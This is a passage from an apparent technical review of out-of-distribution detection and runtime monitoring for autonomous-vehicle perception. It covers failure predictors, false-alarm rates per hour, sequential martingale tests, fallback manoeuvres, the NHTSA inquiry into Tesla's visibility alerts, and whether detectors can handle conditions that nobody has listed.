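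Mean accuracy gives weaker support. This metric is the share of each class's pixels that the model labels correctly, averaged over classes. It rose from 62.84% to 65.19% for ResNet-50, but for the other two models it fell by about 0.1 percentage points when the filter went from half the images to a quarter.

A vehicle could not use the filter in this form either, because the filter keeps a fixed share of a complete set of images, while a vehicle's warning system has to process each image as it arrives. Keser and colleagues also did not compare their filter with one based on the segmentation model's uncertainty, which might have found the errors with less computation.

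### Rejecting pixels

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) had earlier applied the same idea to single pixels in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*. For three segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, they computed the Mahalanobis distance of each pixel's class probabilities from the typical probabilities for its predicted class, and rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain, and risk is one minus the intersection over union on those pixels.

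They then set a hypothetical safety requirement of at most 15% risk with at least 50% coverage. The table shows results for their most robust model, DeepLab with a ResNet-101 network. AUROC here measures how well the distance separates misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones.

| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
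| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

Rejection worked where the model already made few errors. On the American images the model made many more errors and the distance was worse at finding them, so meeting the risk limit meant rejecting almost the whole picture. With a second model, PSPNet, stricter rejection increased the risk on several datasets because it removed a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones. PSPNet had been the best of the three models on Cityscapes but was clearly worse than DeepLab with ResNet-101 on the American images, so accuracy on familiar images did not predict which model would remain accurate on unfamiliar ones.

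These results are a best case, because Henriksson and colleagues scaled the thresholds separately for each image, which they say is not feasible on a vehicle. However, some of the errors may not be real, because A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does and the cameras differ.

*Monitoring perception reliability in autonomous driving* (Goyal, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a more favourable result for a network that estimates depth. An autoencoder's reconstruction error could not separate familiar from OOD images in all scenarios. Two other scores separated them fairly well and were highly correlated with the depth error. One was based on the likelihood that a generative model assigns to an image, and the other on distances between self-supervised features.

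A high correlation between an out-of-distribution score and the network's error, measured over mixed conditions, can overstate how well the score predicts error on a single image. Suppose both are low on clear days and high in storms. They will be correlated even if the score is unrelated to the error among the storm images. Such a score can detect the storm but can't identify the images on which the network has failed.

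### Predicting missed objects

Failure prediction estimates whether the perception model is wrong without measuring how unfamiliar the input is. Developers run the trained model on labelled images, record where it fails, and train a second network to predict those failures from the model's features.

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a predictor of errors for camera-based object detectors. They marked an image as an error if the object detector missed at least one labelled vehicle or person. Their predictor takes a summary of the features from each of four layers and learns how much weight to give each layer. The table compares its AUROC with that of a predictor that uses only the object detector's confidence scores.

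| Data and object detector | Confidence only | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The extra layers helped a good deal on KITTI but hardly at all on BDD100K, which has much more varied weather and light. A predictor with a high AUROC could also miss many of the images with errors. With DETR on KITTI, the new predictor missed 21% of them at its chosen threshold, while an older method that used only the last layer missed 6%.

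*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) allows a direct comparison between novelty and learned failure prediction on lidar data. The monitored model was CenterPoint, a widely used lidar object detector, run on 6,019 scans from nuScenes. A scan counted as an error if CenterPoint missed a road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. That happened in 918 scans, about 15%.

| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when 95% of errors are caught |
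|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the object detector | 0.44 | 96% |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free scans | 0.62 | 87% |
| Trained on known misses, four scans | 0.70 | 76% |

The distance to error-free scans, a novelty score, gave some information about errors, and training on known misses added more. Confidence predicted errors worse than chance, probably because scans with a missed object tend to contain many objects, at least one of which the detector finds with high confidence. The best monitor used four successive scans, but the history helped only a little, since a version with a single scan reached 0.69.

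None of these monitors is close to usable as an alarm by itself. To catch 95% of the errors, the best one would have to flag about 4,700 of the 6,019 scans. About 18% of the flagged scans would contain an error, compared with 15% of all scans. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a supporting signal that takes little computation.

Another approach predicts quality from a second task. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, 2021) describes a network that labels an image and also estimates its depth. A simple regression converts the quality of the depth estimate into a predicted mIoU. This is useful because a vehicle can measure distances, for example with lidar, but cannot measure the correct label. The approach fails when the network does well on one task and badly on the other. For example, it may estimate the right depth for a poster of a person but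 give it the wrong label.

### Predicting misbehaviour

A wrong label doesn't always cause a driving error, so researchers who study misbehaviour prediction try to predict failures of the whole vehicle, such as leaving the lane or crashing. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues introduced the approach for automated driving in 2020. Stocco later treated uncommon attention maps as a sign of unexpected conditions. These maps show which parts of an image influence the network most.

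In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested whether a driving network's uncertainty distinguished safe driving from driving that led to a failure. They computed the uncertainty continuously in a simulator, using Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, and they conclude that the approach is viable for fail-safe mechanisms. A simulator makes such a test possible because it can produce many crashes, but it limits the failures to those it can represent.

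Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, use prediction before deployment instead. Their tool, Foresee, computes possible future positions of the simulated car, identifies near misses, and varies the scene slightly around each one, because a slight change can turn a near miss into a crash. It exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and ran 1.4 times as fast. The search could also give a failure predictor examples of slight departures that it would otherwise lack.

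### Disagreement between sensors

A car with several sensors can compare their results. If the camera model misses a pedestrian in fog and the lidar model finds one, the disagreement reveals the error without measuring how familiar the input is. If both models find the pedestrian, the car raises no alarm.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes such a monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3. In one scene, the camera model classified a poster as a truck, while the lidar model did not assign it to any vehicle class. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) reports small tests with a model vehicle and a wooden dummy. When only one of two sensors detected the dummy in the monitored area, the monitor reported inconsistent object lists. Both papers describe demonstrations and give no error rates for traffic.

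Disagreement between the camera and radar doesn't show which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests, as an optional extension, comparing each sensor's result with a scene predicted from previous moments. If the camera's result differs from the prediction more than the radar's does, the camera is more likely to be wrong.

Sensors also disagree in ordinary conditions. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares camera-only and lidar-only models on about 400,000 labelled objects and finds that an object's physical cross-section, not its distance, determines which sensor detects it. The causes of disagreement do change with distance, and detections made only by the camera peak at 10 to 30 m. A monitor that treated every disagreement as an error would therefore raise many alarms on familiar streets.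 It needs data on how often the sensors normally disagree about similar objects at similar distances.

The method's most serious weakness is that it misses errors that both models make. A flat tyre at 50 m returns only a few lidar points, and the camera model may label it as road. Both models would then classify the lane as clear.

### Tests for harmful shift

The methods so far give a verdict on single moments. Statistical tests for harmful shift ask whether a model has become less accurate over a longer period. If R₀ is the average error under the original conditions and R_t the average error over the first t inputs in use, the test raises an alarm when it is statistically confident that

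R_t > R₀ + ε

where ε is the deterioration that the developer will tolerate. Fog that leaves the error unchanged causes no alarm, except for false ones, whose probability the test limits in advance.

Measuring the error is difficult. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) requires correct labels, although they may arrive late. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) does not, but it has to estimate the error by other means, so its alarms are only as accurate as that estimate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also applies a sequential test to a series of estimated errors.

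An average over the whole drive also reacts slowly. If a car drives for an hour and then spends a minute in a fog bank, where the error rate rises from 5% to 50%, the average rises by only 0.7 percentage points. Tests that look for a recent change react faster, but they still take much longer to detect a small increase in error than a large one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) reports that the average delay grows with the inverse square of the increase. If a rise of 20 points took 10 seconds to detect, a rise of 5 points would take 160 seconds. These tests are therefore better suited to a manufacturer monitoring a fleet over weeks than to a car that has to brake.

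### Error predictors on near inputs

A predictor trained on known failures might still work when appearance changes slightly. An object detector probably misses small, faint objects in light fog, and it misses similar objects at long range in clear weather. The predictor may therefore have already learned the signs of such misses.

The published tests do not settle whether an error predictor works on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Keser and Knoll, like Yatbaz and colleagues, tested their predictors on the same datasets they had used for training. The layer weights in *LFA* give some reason for doubt. With Faster R-CNN, the predictor gave the most weight to the second layer on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K, so a predictor trained on one dataset might rely on the wrong cues in the other. Henriksson and colleagues' distance, which was fitted to correctly labelled pixels, also became worse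 at finding errors outside Cityscapes.

*Gating Before Commitment* (2026) reports a rare test of a driving monitor outside its original conditions. The monitor checks whether a planned manoeuvre is still safe to begin. It triggered falsely 0.34 times a minute on uneventful urban scenes and 7.5 times a minute on motorway recordings from another dataset. Part of the increase is because the monitor ran its check five times as often in the motorway test. The false-trigger rate per check rose from about 0.3% to 1.3%, but the urban figure is based on only two triggers.

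The training labels make it hard to learn to predict when an object detector will miss an unfamiliar object. Keser and Knoll recorded a failure only when the detector missed a vehicle or a person, and Yatbaz and colleagues only when it missed one of eight kinds of road user. If the detector missed a tyre in the lane, both procedures would have labelled the scene as error-free, and their predictors could learn from it that the detector had made no mistake.

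## What happens when a detector runs on a moving vehicle?

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of familiar and OOD images, but a vehicle's camera records for hours, and nearly all of its images are familiar. So even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct alarms.

### False alarms per hour

Suppose a detector scores 10 frames a second and flags 5% of familiar frames, the rate that Keser and colleagues aimed for in their weather tests. In an hour of driving, it scores 36,000 frames and flags 1,800 of them even if nothing unfamiliar appears. If one frame in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 90% of those, it correctly flags about 32 frames an hour and still raises about 1,800 false alarms.

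| | OOD frames | Familiar frames |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 1,798 |
| Passed | 4 | 34,166 |

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of them to be correct. The detector's AUROC does not reflect this problem.

Frame counts also leave out how the alarms are spread over time. The 1,800 false alarms could come one at a time, every two seconds, or form a single three-minute alarm in an unusual tunnel. The 36 OOD frames could all show one tyre in view for 3.6 seconds. Evaluators should therefore also measure the number of separate alarms per hour and the share of objects or fog banks that the detector catches in time.

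The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. The next table shows the share of OOD frames missed, using the bell curves from the earlier example of overlapping scores. Here, d is the distance in standard deviations between the average familiar and OOD scores.

| False alarms per hour | d = 5 | d = 3 | d = 1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.04% | 9% | 74% | 87% |
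| 36 | 3% | 54% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 85% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

At one false alarm an hour, the detector catches most frames that differ clearly from the training data (d = 5), but only about one in 5,000 of those that differ slightly (d = 0.5). A threshold that keeps false alarms tolerable for passengers may therefore make the detector useless for near-distribution inputs.

To set such a threshold, the developer would also need many hours of familiar driving data, including rare but harmless scenes. The 500 Cityscapes validation images are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate of one in 36,000.

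### Pooling frames over time

A vehicle can average the scores of several frames before comparing them with a threshold. If the frames are independent, averaging n of them divides the standard deviation by √n and leaves the means unchanged, so the separation grows from d to d√n. With d = 0.5 and 25 frames, it grows to 2.5, and the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate falls from 87% to about 20%.

Consecutive frames, however, are strongly correlated. If every pair of frames has a correlation of ρ, the average of n frames is worth only

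n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 25 frames and d = 0.5, this gives the following results.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent frames | Separation | OOD cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 83% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 87% |

In practice, the correlation between frames falls as the car reaches new scenery, so waiting longer does help. If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring frames and falls by another 10% with each further frame, about 475 frames carry as much information as 25 independent ones. Recording them takes 47.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 660 metres.

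That delay may be acceptable for fog that lasts many kilometres, as long as the car isn't already driving too fast for the visibility, but it is too long for an object that is in view for one second. Even a window of 25 frames takes 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 90 metres before it begins to brake. For objects, a better method is to follow each suspicious region from frame to frame and pool only its scores. The rest of the street then doesn't dilute the signal, but the car still loses time with every frame it waits for.

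### A sequential test

The developer must choose the length of a fixed window in advance. A sequential test instead updates its evidence after every frame and raises an alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. One such test, the conformal martingale, works like a series of bets against the assumption that the frames are familiar.

The developer first collects the OOD scores of familiar images that played no part in training, say 999 of them. For each new frame, the monitor counts how many of these scores are at least as high as the new one and computes

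p = (count + 1) / (999 + 1)

A frame gets a p-value of 0.05 when 49 scores are higher than its own. On familiar frames, all p-values are about equally likely. In fog, low p-values become more common, and the monitor bets on that increase.

The monitor starts with a capital of 1. In a simple version, it multiplies the capital by 2.9 if p is at most 0.05 and by 0.9 otherwise. On familiar frames, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the probability that the capital ever reaches a level C by chance is at most 1/C.

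On a long familiar drive, the capital would shrink almost to nothing and take too long to recover when fog appeared. A practical version therefore resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at most one false alarm every C frames. At 10 frames a second, setting C to 36,000 limits false alarms to an average of one an hour.

We can roughly estimate how long this test would take from the miss rates that Keser and colleagues measured in light artificial fog. Their thresholds accepted 95% of familiar images, so a flagged image has a p-value of at most 0.05. With the Grounding DINO detector, the 64% of foggy images that were flagged would each multiply the capital by 2.9, and the 36% that were missed would each multiply it by 0.9, for an average compound growth of about 90% per frame.

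| Features, with a normalising flow | Single images missed | Approximate time to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 36% | 1.6 seconds |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 52% | 2.3 seconds |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 67% | 3.7 seconds |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 83% | 11 seconds |

These times were calculated, not measured on a drive, and they assume that frames are independent. They are encouraging because even a detector that misses the fog in 83% of single images would detect it within seconds, with no more than one false alarm an hour.

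Correlation between frames can undermine both the times and the guarantee. Suppose a car waits at a red light in front of an unusual but familiar building, and the frame has a p-value of 0.04. The next frames are almost identical, so the monitor wins the same bet repeatedly. After ten frames, or one second, its capital passes 36,000 and it raises a false alarm. A developer could let the monitor bet only after the car has moved some distance, but it would then take longer to detect fog.

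The same arithmetic makes this test too slow for brief events. An object in view for one second provides ten frames, and the monitor would need all ten to have low p-values. With factors of 10.5 and 0.5 instead of 2.9 and 0.9, it would need only five. But its capital would then tend to shrink in light fog with the DINOv2 detector, so one setting can't work well for both brief events and light fog.

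### Detectors that adapt during a drive

A detector can update its reference for what is familiar as conditions change, rather than compare every frame with the same fixed data. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, DART, which is meant for cases where familiar and unfamiliar objects change in appearance in the same way, as when a known and an unknown kind of vehicle are both in fog.

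DART stores two points in feature space, called prototypes. One is the average of the images currently counted as familiar, and the other is the average of those counted as OOD. If a new image lies at distance d_F from the familiar prototype and d_O from the OOD prototype, its OOD score is

s(x) = d_F / (d_F + d_O)

For example, an image at distances of 2 and 6 gets a score of 0.25. (DART itself uses one minus this value.)

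The method processes unlabelled images in batches, so it has to estimate which are familiar. For the first batch, it uses the maximum softmax probability and picks the threshold that divides the values most clearly into two groups. Each group's average features become its prototype. In each later batch, the method scores the images with the formula above, divides them in the same way, discards images far from their assigned prototype, and moves each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average. It does this for several layers of the network and averages the scores, because some changes, such as blur, mainly affect early layers. The network's weights stay fixed, and the method needs no training data after deployment.

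Lee, Yang and colleagues tested DART on general photographs, applying 15 kinds of strong distortion to both familiar and OOD pictures. The table shows averages over five OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the familiar data. "Missed" is the share of OOD pictures that a detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Detector | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| DART | 0.89 | 19% |
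| ODIN | 0.80 | 59% |
| Maximum softmax | 0.73 | 72% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.38 | 96% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.26 | 98% |

The two detectors that compare images with the undistorted training data did much worse than chance. DART's average also hides its 69% miss rate on ImageNet-O, a collection of pictures that ordinary classifiers tend to label confidently and wrongly. It missed at most 9% of the pictures in each of the other four collections.

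The main tests used batches that were half familiar and half OOD, a far higher OOD share than in ordinary traffic. Lee, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a severe imbalance can make the prototypes unstable, but they report reliable tracking with 1% OOD images once the prototypes have settled. That is still ten times the share in the example at the start of this section. The method also divides every batch into two groups, even when nothing in it is unfamiliar, so after an hour of ordinary traffic the OOD prototype might represent shaded streets or large trucks.

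Wrong guesses can also reinforce themselves, because they move the prototypes that determine the next guesses. In the worst case, the two prototypes change places. DART therefore regularly compares the prototypes with images that have high softmax probabilities and swaps them if they appear to be reversed. A version without this check failed badly on images with one kind of sensor noise.

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can also miss slow changes. Suppose it updates its average score for familiar inputs once a second, keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one. If fog raises the scores by 3 standard deviations within 10 seconds, they end up about 1.8 standard deviations above the running average, which the monitor can detect. If the same fog thickens over 10 minutes, the scores are never more than about 0.05 above the average, and the car reaches dense fog without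 an alarm. A lens that gets dirty over several weeks would be even harder to detect.

DART is supposed to detect unfamiliar objects in fog without flagging the fog itself, so a car that uses it would need another monitor for the fog. That monitor could compare the adapted average with a fixed average from the original training data and raise an alarm when they differ too much, however slowly the difference arose.

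### What the vehicle does after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues treat responding to alerts as part of deploying a model. Developers have to define the fallback, a way to assess the alert's impact, and steps to correct the cause. The fallback can itself cause a crash, so its risk limits how many false alarms are acceptable.

In the first table, there are about 55 false alarms for each correct one. If the vehicle responds to every alarm in the same way, the response reduces overall harm only if it prevents more than about 55 times as much harm after a correct alarm as it causes after a false one. Easing off the accelerator might meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a motorway probably would not.

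Sudden braking is dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 100 km/h, 28 metres apart, and the first brakes at 7 m/s². If the second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the cars would need to have started about 42 metres apart to avoid a collision. If the first car slows at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about 3 metres before the second driver, braking hard, matches its speed. Gentle braking is therefore a safer response to an uncertain alarm, but it would not stop the car in time to avoid a lost tyre 60 metres ahead.

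A stopped car no longer needs to perceive the road ahead, but in a live lane it is a hazard to other traffic, particularly in the fog that caused the alarm. Pulling over is safer if there is a hard shoulder, but to reach it the car has to change lanes using the same perception model that the alarm indicates may be unreliable, unless another sensor confirms that the way is clear.

Handing control to the driver works only if the driver has time to understand the situation. At 110 km/h, a warning three seconds before a collision leaves 92 metres. An attentive driver may brake in time, but someone who has been looking at a phone may spend most of that distance working out what is wrong. Frequent false alarms make this worse because drivers learn to ignore warnings.

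A vehicle can also vary its response with the score and the type of alarm. In fog, for example, it could slow down until it can stop within the visible distance. With a visibility of 50 metres, a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 m/s², it could travel at up to about 73 km/h. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the limit is about 59 km/h. A mild response permits a lower threshold, so the detector is more likely to catch slight changes.

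In a fleet, the same fog bank can trigger alarms in many vehicles at once. If 500 driverless cars stop and 20 remote operators each need two minutes to help a car, helping them all takes 50 minutes. Meanwhile, the stopped cars may block traffic and emergency services. A software update that shifts the detector's scores could cause the same problem in clear weather. Testing one vehicle at a time would not reveal this problem.

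### Counting crashes instead of alarms

AUROC doesn't measure when an alarm is raised or what effect the fallback has. A more direct test would be to run the same simulated drives with and without the monitor, then compare the numbers of crashes and needless stops, including any crashes the fallback causes. Two monitors with the same AUROC could get very different results on this test if one raised its alarms two seconds earlier.

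Some of the experiments described earlier come close to this. Grewal and colleagues tested the warning in a simulator, but not the response to it. The rule based on the uncertainty of planned paths changed how the simulated car drove, but the reported benefit was a higher driving score, not a number of crashes avoided. The urban false-trigger rate in *Gating Before Commitment* works out to about 20 an hour, which would be a serious burden if each false trigger caused hard braking.

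Road tests can measure a monitor's real effect on crashes, but crashes are rare. If cars without the monitor crashed once every million kilometres, cars with it would have to drive about three million kilometres in comparable weather and traffic without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their crash rate was lower.

### The inquiry into Tesla's degradation detection

A US inquiry provides rare evidence about a visibility alarm in customers' cars. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires constant driver supervision. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to recognise when poor visibility impairs the cameras.

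The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether this system detects such conditions and warns drivers in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) opened the current engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. A second document with the same title closes the preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA began in October 2024 after four reported crashes.

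In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA's later letter to Tesla lists these conditions as glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions where FSD gave no alert or gave it too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

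Tesla began developing an update to the system in June 2024. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

The inquiry also addresses the trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the regulator asks for the thresholds that trigger alerts and for any changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. It also asks how those changes affected missed detections. Another question is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. This matters because a correct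 detection can still fail to protect anyone if the driver doesn't notice the alert.

The inquiry concerns what NHTSA calls an "alleged defect" and is not a finding that one exists. Most of Tesla's explanation of the crashes is not public. At Tesla's request, NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September 2026 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, lists no recall or closure in this inquiry after the March upgrade.

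Tesla's design is not public either, so the crashes are not evidence for or against any particular method of OOD detection. The letter refers to training data and classification thresholds for two versions of a "Vision Failsafe", which suggests a classifier trained on examples of poor visibility. Detecting poor visibility should be easier than detecting a condition that nobody anticipated, because developers can collect examples of it.

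The nine crashes also can't provide a miss rate, because they don't show how often FSD met glare or fog and warned the driver in time. Nor do they show how often it warned unnecessarily. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the numbers of correct and false detections, but the answers may remain confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of an earlier answer, so no public version of that answer exists.

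## Can a detector protect against conditions that nobody has listed?

A written ODD can exclude only conditions that somebody has thought of. Hawkins, in *Practical guidance*, advises developers to describe the lighting in the ODD if their cameras work poorly in bright, slanting sunlight, but they can do so only after discovering the weakness. The international specification for ODDs, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, arranges attributes such as road type, weather, lighting and airborne particles in a hierarchy. Ten attributes with five values each allow nearly 10 million combinations, but these may not include a strip of wet tar that shines like a lane marking.

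A detector compares images with the training data, so nobody has to list a condition such as tar in advance. Developers hope that any condition that breaks the perception model will also make the image look unfamiliar, so that the detector flags it. This works only if the condition raises the OOD score past a threshold that the developer set without knowing about the condition.

### Corner cases defined by the training data

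Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) express this hope most explicitly in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. Corner cases are rare or difficult situations, and earlier classifications define them by example, such as failed pixels, fog or an unfamiliar animal. Schmidt and colleagues object that these lists ignore what a model has learned. For example, one classification counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, but they mention automated systems from BMW and Daimler that operate only in traffic jams.

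They define a new image x with the correct label y as a corner case if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_D is the distribution of the training data. Fog is a corner case for a model trained on Cityscapes, but it stops being one when developers add enough foggy images to the training data. The definition contains no list of conditions, and Schmidt and colleagues describe it as free of manual specification.

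The detector needs a way to estimate P_D, the distribution the training images come from. An estimate that counted only the images in the training set would give zero probability to every new image, including the next frame of a familiar street. The estimator therefore has to assign some probability to images similar to the training images, and which images count as similar depends on the features it uses.

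Their framework has separate branches for unfamiliar objects and for changes in appearance. The object branch uses the pixel-level uncertainty of a segmentation network, either U3HS or Prior2Former (P2F). The appearance branch averages the network's features over the whole image and compares the result with the training images, using nearest neighbours or a Gaussian mixture. The table shows the AUROC for the mixture, fitted to U3HS features from Cityscapes, and for each network's average pixel uncertainty.

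| Test images | Gaussian mixture | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.998 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A2D2 (Germany) | 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| ACDC (real bad weather) | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 0.991 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Cityscapes with artificial fog | 0.845 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The mixture had no examples of any of these conditions, so its first four results are the best evidence that a detector could protect against conditions nobody has listed. However, the three highest scores are for images from other cameras, and Schmidt and colleagues suggest that a difference in cameras explains why the score for rain was slightly lower. A2D2 also shows German streets, so the near-perfect score there may mean that the detector is recognising a different camera rather than a new danger on the road.

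Fog leaves the camera and the streets unchanged. Schmidt and colleagues tested three strengths of fog on Cityscapes, then added the same three to *Lost and Found*.

| Visibility | AUROC, Cityscapes | FPR95, Cityscapes | mIoU of P2F, Cityscapes | AUROC, Lost and Found | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 0.678 | 84% | 75.8% | 0.605 | 92% |
| 300 m | 0.872 | 45% | 73.6% | 0.703 | 85% |
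| 150 m | 0.985 | 7% | 68.5% | 0.882 | 48% |

Schmidt and colleagues do not state which error their FPR95 measures, but a value of 84% is far too high for a useful alarm whichever error it measures.

They reply that light fog is a less critical corner case, because detection improves as the fog degrades segmentation more. The figures fit this explanation, but the reported correlations, all stronger than 0.92, come from only three fog levels. The comparison also leaves out accuracy on clear images, so it doesn't show how much the lightest fog reduces accuracy.

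The results for *Lost and Found* are harder to dismiss because its recordings share the region and camera settings of Cityscapes. Even with the same fog, the FPR95 at 150 m rose from 7% to 48%. A fog result that changes this much on new recordings is a poor basis for predicting how the detector will behave in an untested condition.

### Why a miss rate needs examples

A developer can set a threshold τ from familiar data alone and measure the false alarm rate on further familiar drives. The miss rate is different for every condition Q:

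miss rate for Q = P(s(x) ≤ τ | x comes from Q)

Measuring how well a detector works in a given condition requires images of that condition, so somebody must first have thought of it or come across it. Any claim about an unlisted condition is an extrapolation from the listed ones.

Thousands of foggy images give a precise miss rate for fog, but they represent only one kind of condition. Suppose a developer drew five kinds of condition at random from all those a car might meet, and the detector passed its tests on all five. The developer could then be 95% confident only that the detector would fail on at most 45% of all kinds. Reducing that limit to 5% would take 59 randomly drawn kinds without a failure. In practice, researchers choose conditions that are well known and easy to record or simulate, so the sample is not random.

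The choice of test can also hide misses. Schmidt and colleagues simulated a sensor failure with white boxes that covered between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image. The detector's AUROC rose with the size of the box, with a rank correlation of 0.997. But they left out smaller boxes because the detector did not reliably catch them. In a two-megapixel image, 0.7% is about 15,000 pixels, or roughly 11 times the area a flat tyre would cover 20 m ahead.

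### The list inside the detector

Even without a list of conditions, a detector responds to some differences and ignores others, depending on how its developers designed it. One branch of Schmidt and colleagues' framework averages features over the whole image, on the assumption that changes in appearance are global, while the other looks for local, unfamiliar objects. A low sun that washes out one lane is a local change in appearance, so it may be too small for the first branch to detect and too unlike an object for the second.

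The network's features depend on the tasks and images used to train it. Keser and colleagues criticise earlier detectors of weather changes partly because they need examples of specific shifts, and use foundation models to avoid this. The developer then doesn't have to list conditions, but the detector depends on the foundation model's pre-training data, which may include fog, snow and lost tyres. Hodge and colleagues warn about this problem, which they call information leakage. If the pre-training data includes fog, a successful fog test is only weak evidence that the detector will work in conditions missing from that data.

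The outliers used to train a detector are a more obvious list. Hodge and colleagues report that models can perform well on the kinds of OOD data they were trained on and poorly on new kinds, as happened with the network that learned to reject cups but not hamsters.

### Withholding conditions from the developer

Better evidence would come from testing a detector on conditions its developer did not know about. An independent evaluator would collect several kinds of shift and give the developer only some of them. The developer would choose the features, score and threshold, and hand over the finished detector. The evaluator would then test it once on the remaining kinds. Withholding new photographs of fog would not be enough if the developer had already used fog.

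Most published tests are easier than detecting conditions that nobody has listed. According to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, most papers on detecting distributional shift add perturbations to test images, so researchers must specify each change before testing it.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) comes closer. In simulated images from a taxiing aircraft, its monitors detected both artificial sensor noise and an airport absent from the training data, with no misses or false alarms. But the experiment used two monitors to distinguish a degraded sensor from a new environment, so its designers had anticipated both kinds of change.

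The miss rates that Keser and colleagues published for real weather allow a small test of how well a detector handles a condition that wasn't used to choose it. From the four detectors with normalising flows, we can choose the one with the lowest average miss rate on three weather conditions, then look up its miss rate on the fourth.

| Condition withheld | Detector chosen | Average missed, other three | Missed, withheld condition | Lowest of the four detectors |
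|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Grounding DINO | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Night | CLIP | 10% | 23% | 2% |
| Rain | Grounding DINO | 5% | 35% | 22% |
| Snow | Grounding DINO | 15% | 4% | 3% |

In every case, another detector would have been better on the withheld condition. For rain, the miss rate estimated from the known conditions was 5%, and the actual rate was seven times as high. The samples are small, and these detectors were already among the best versions on the same images, so a real withheld test could be worse.

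### Starting from fleet failures

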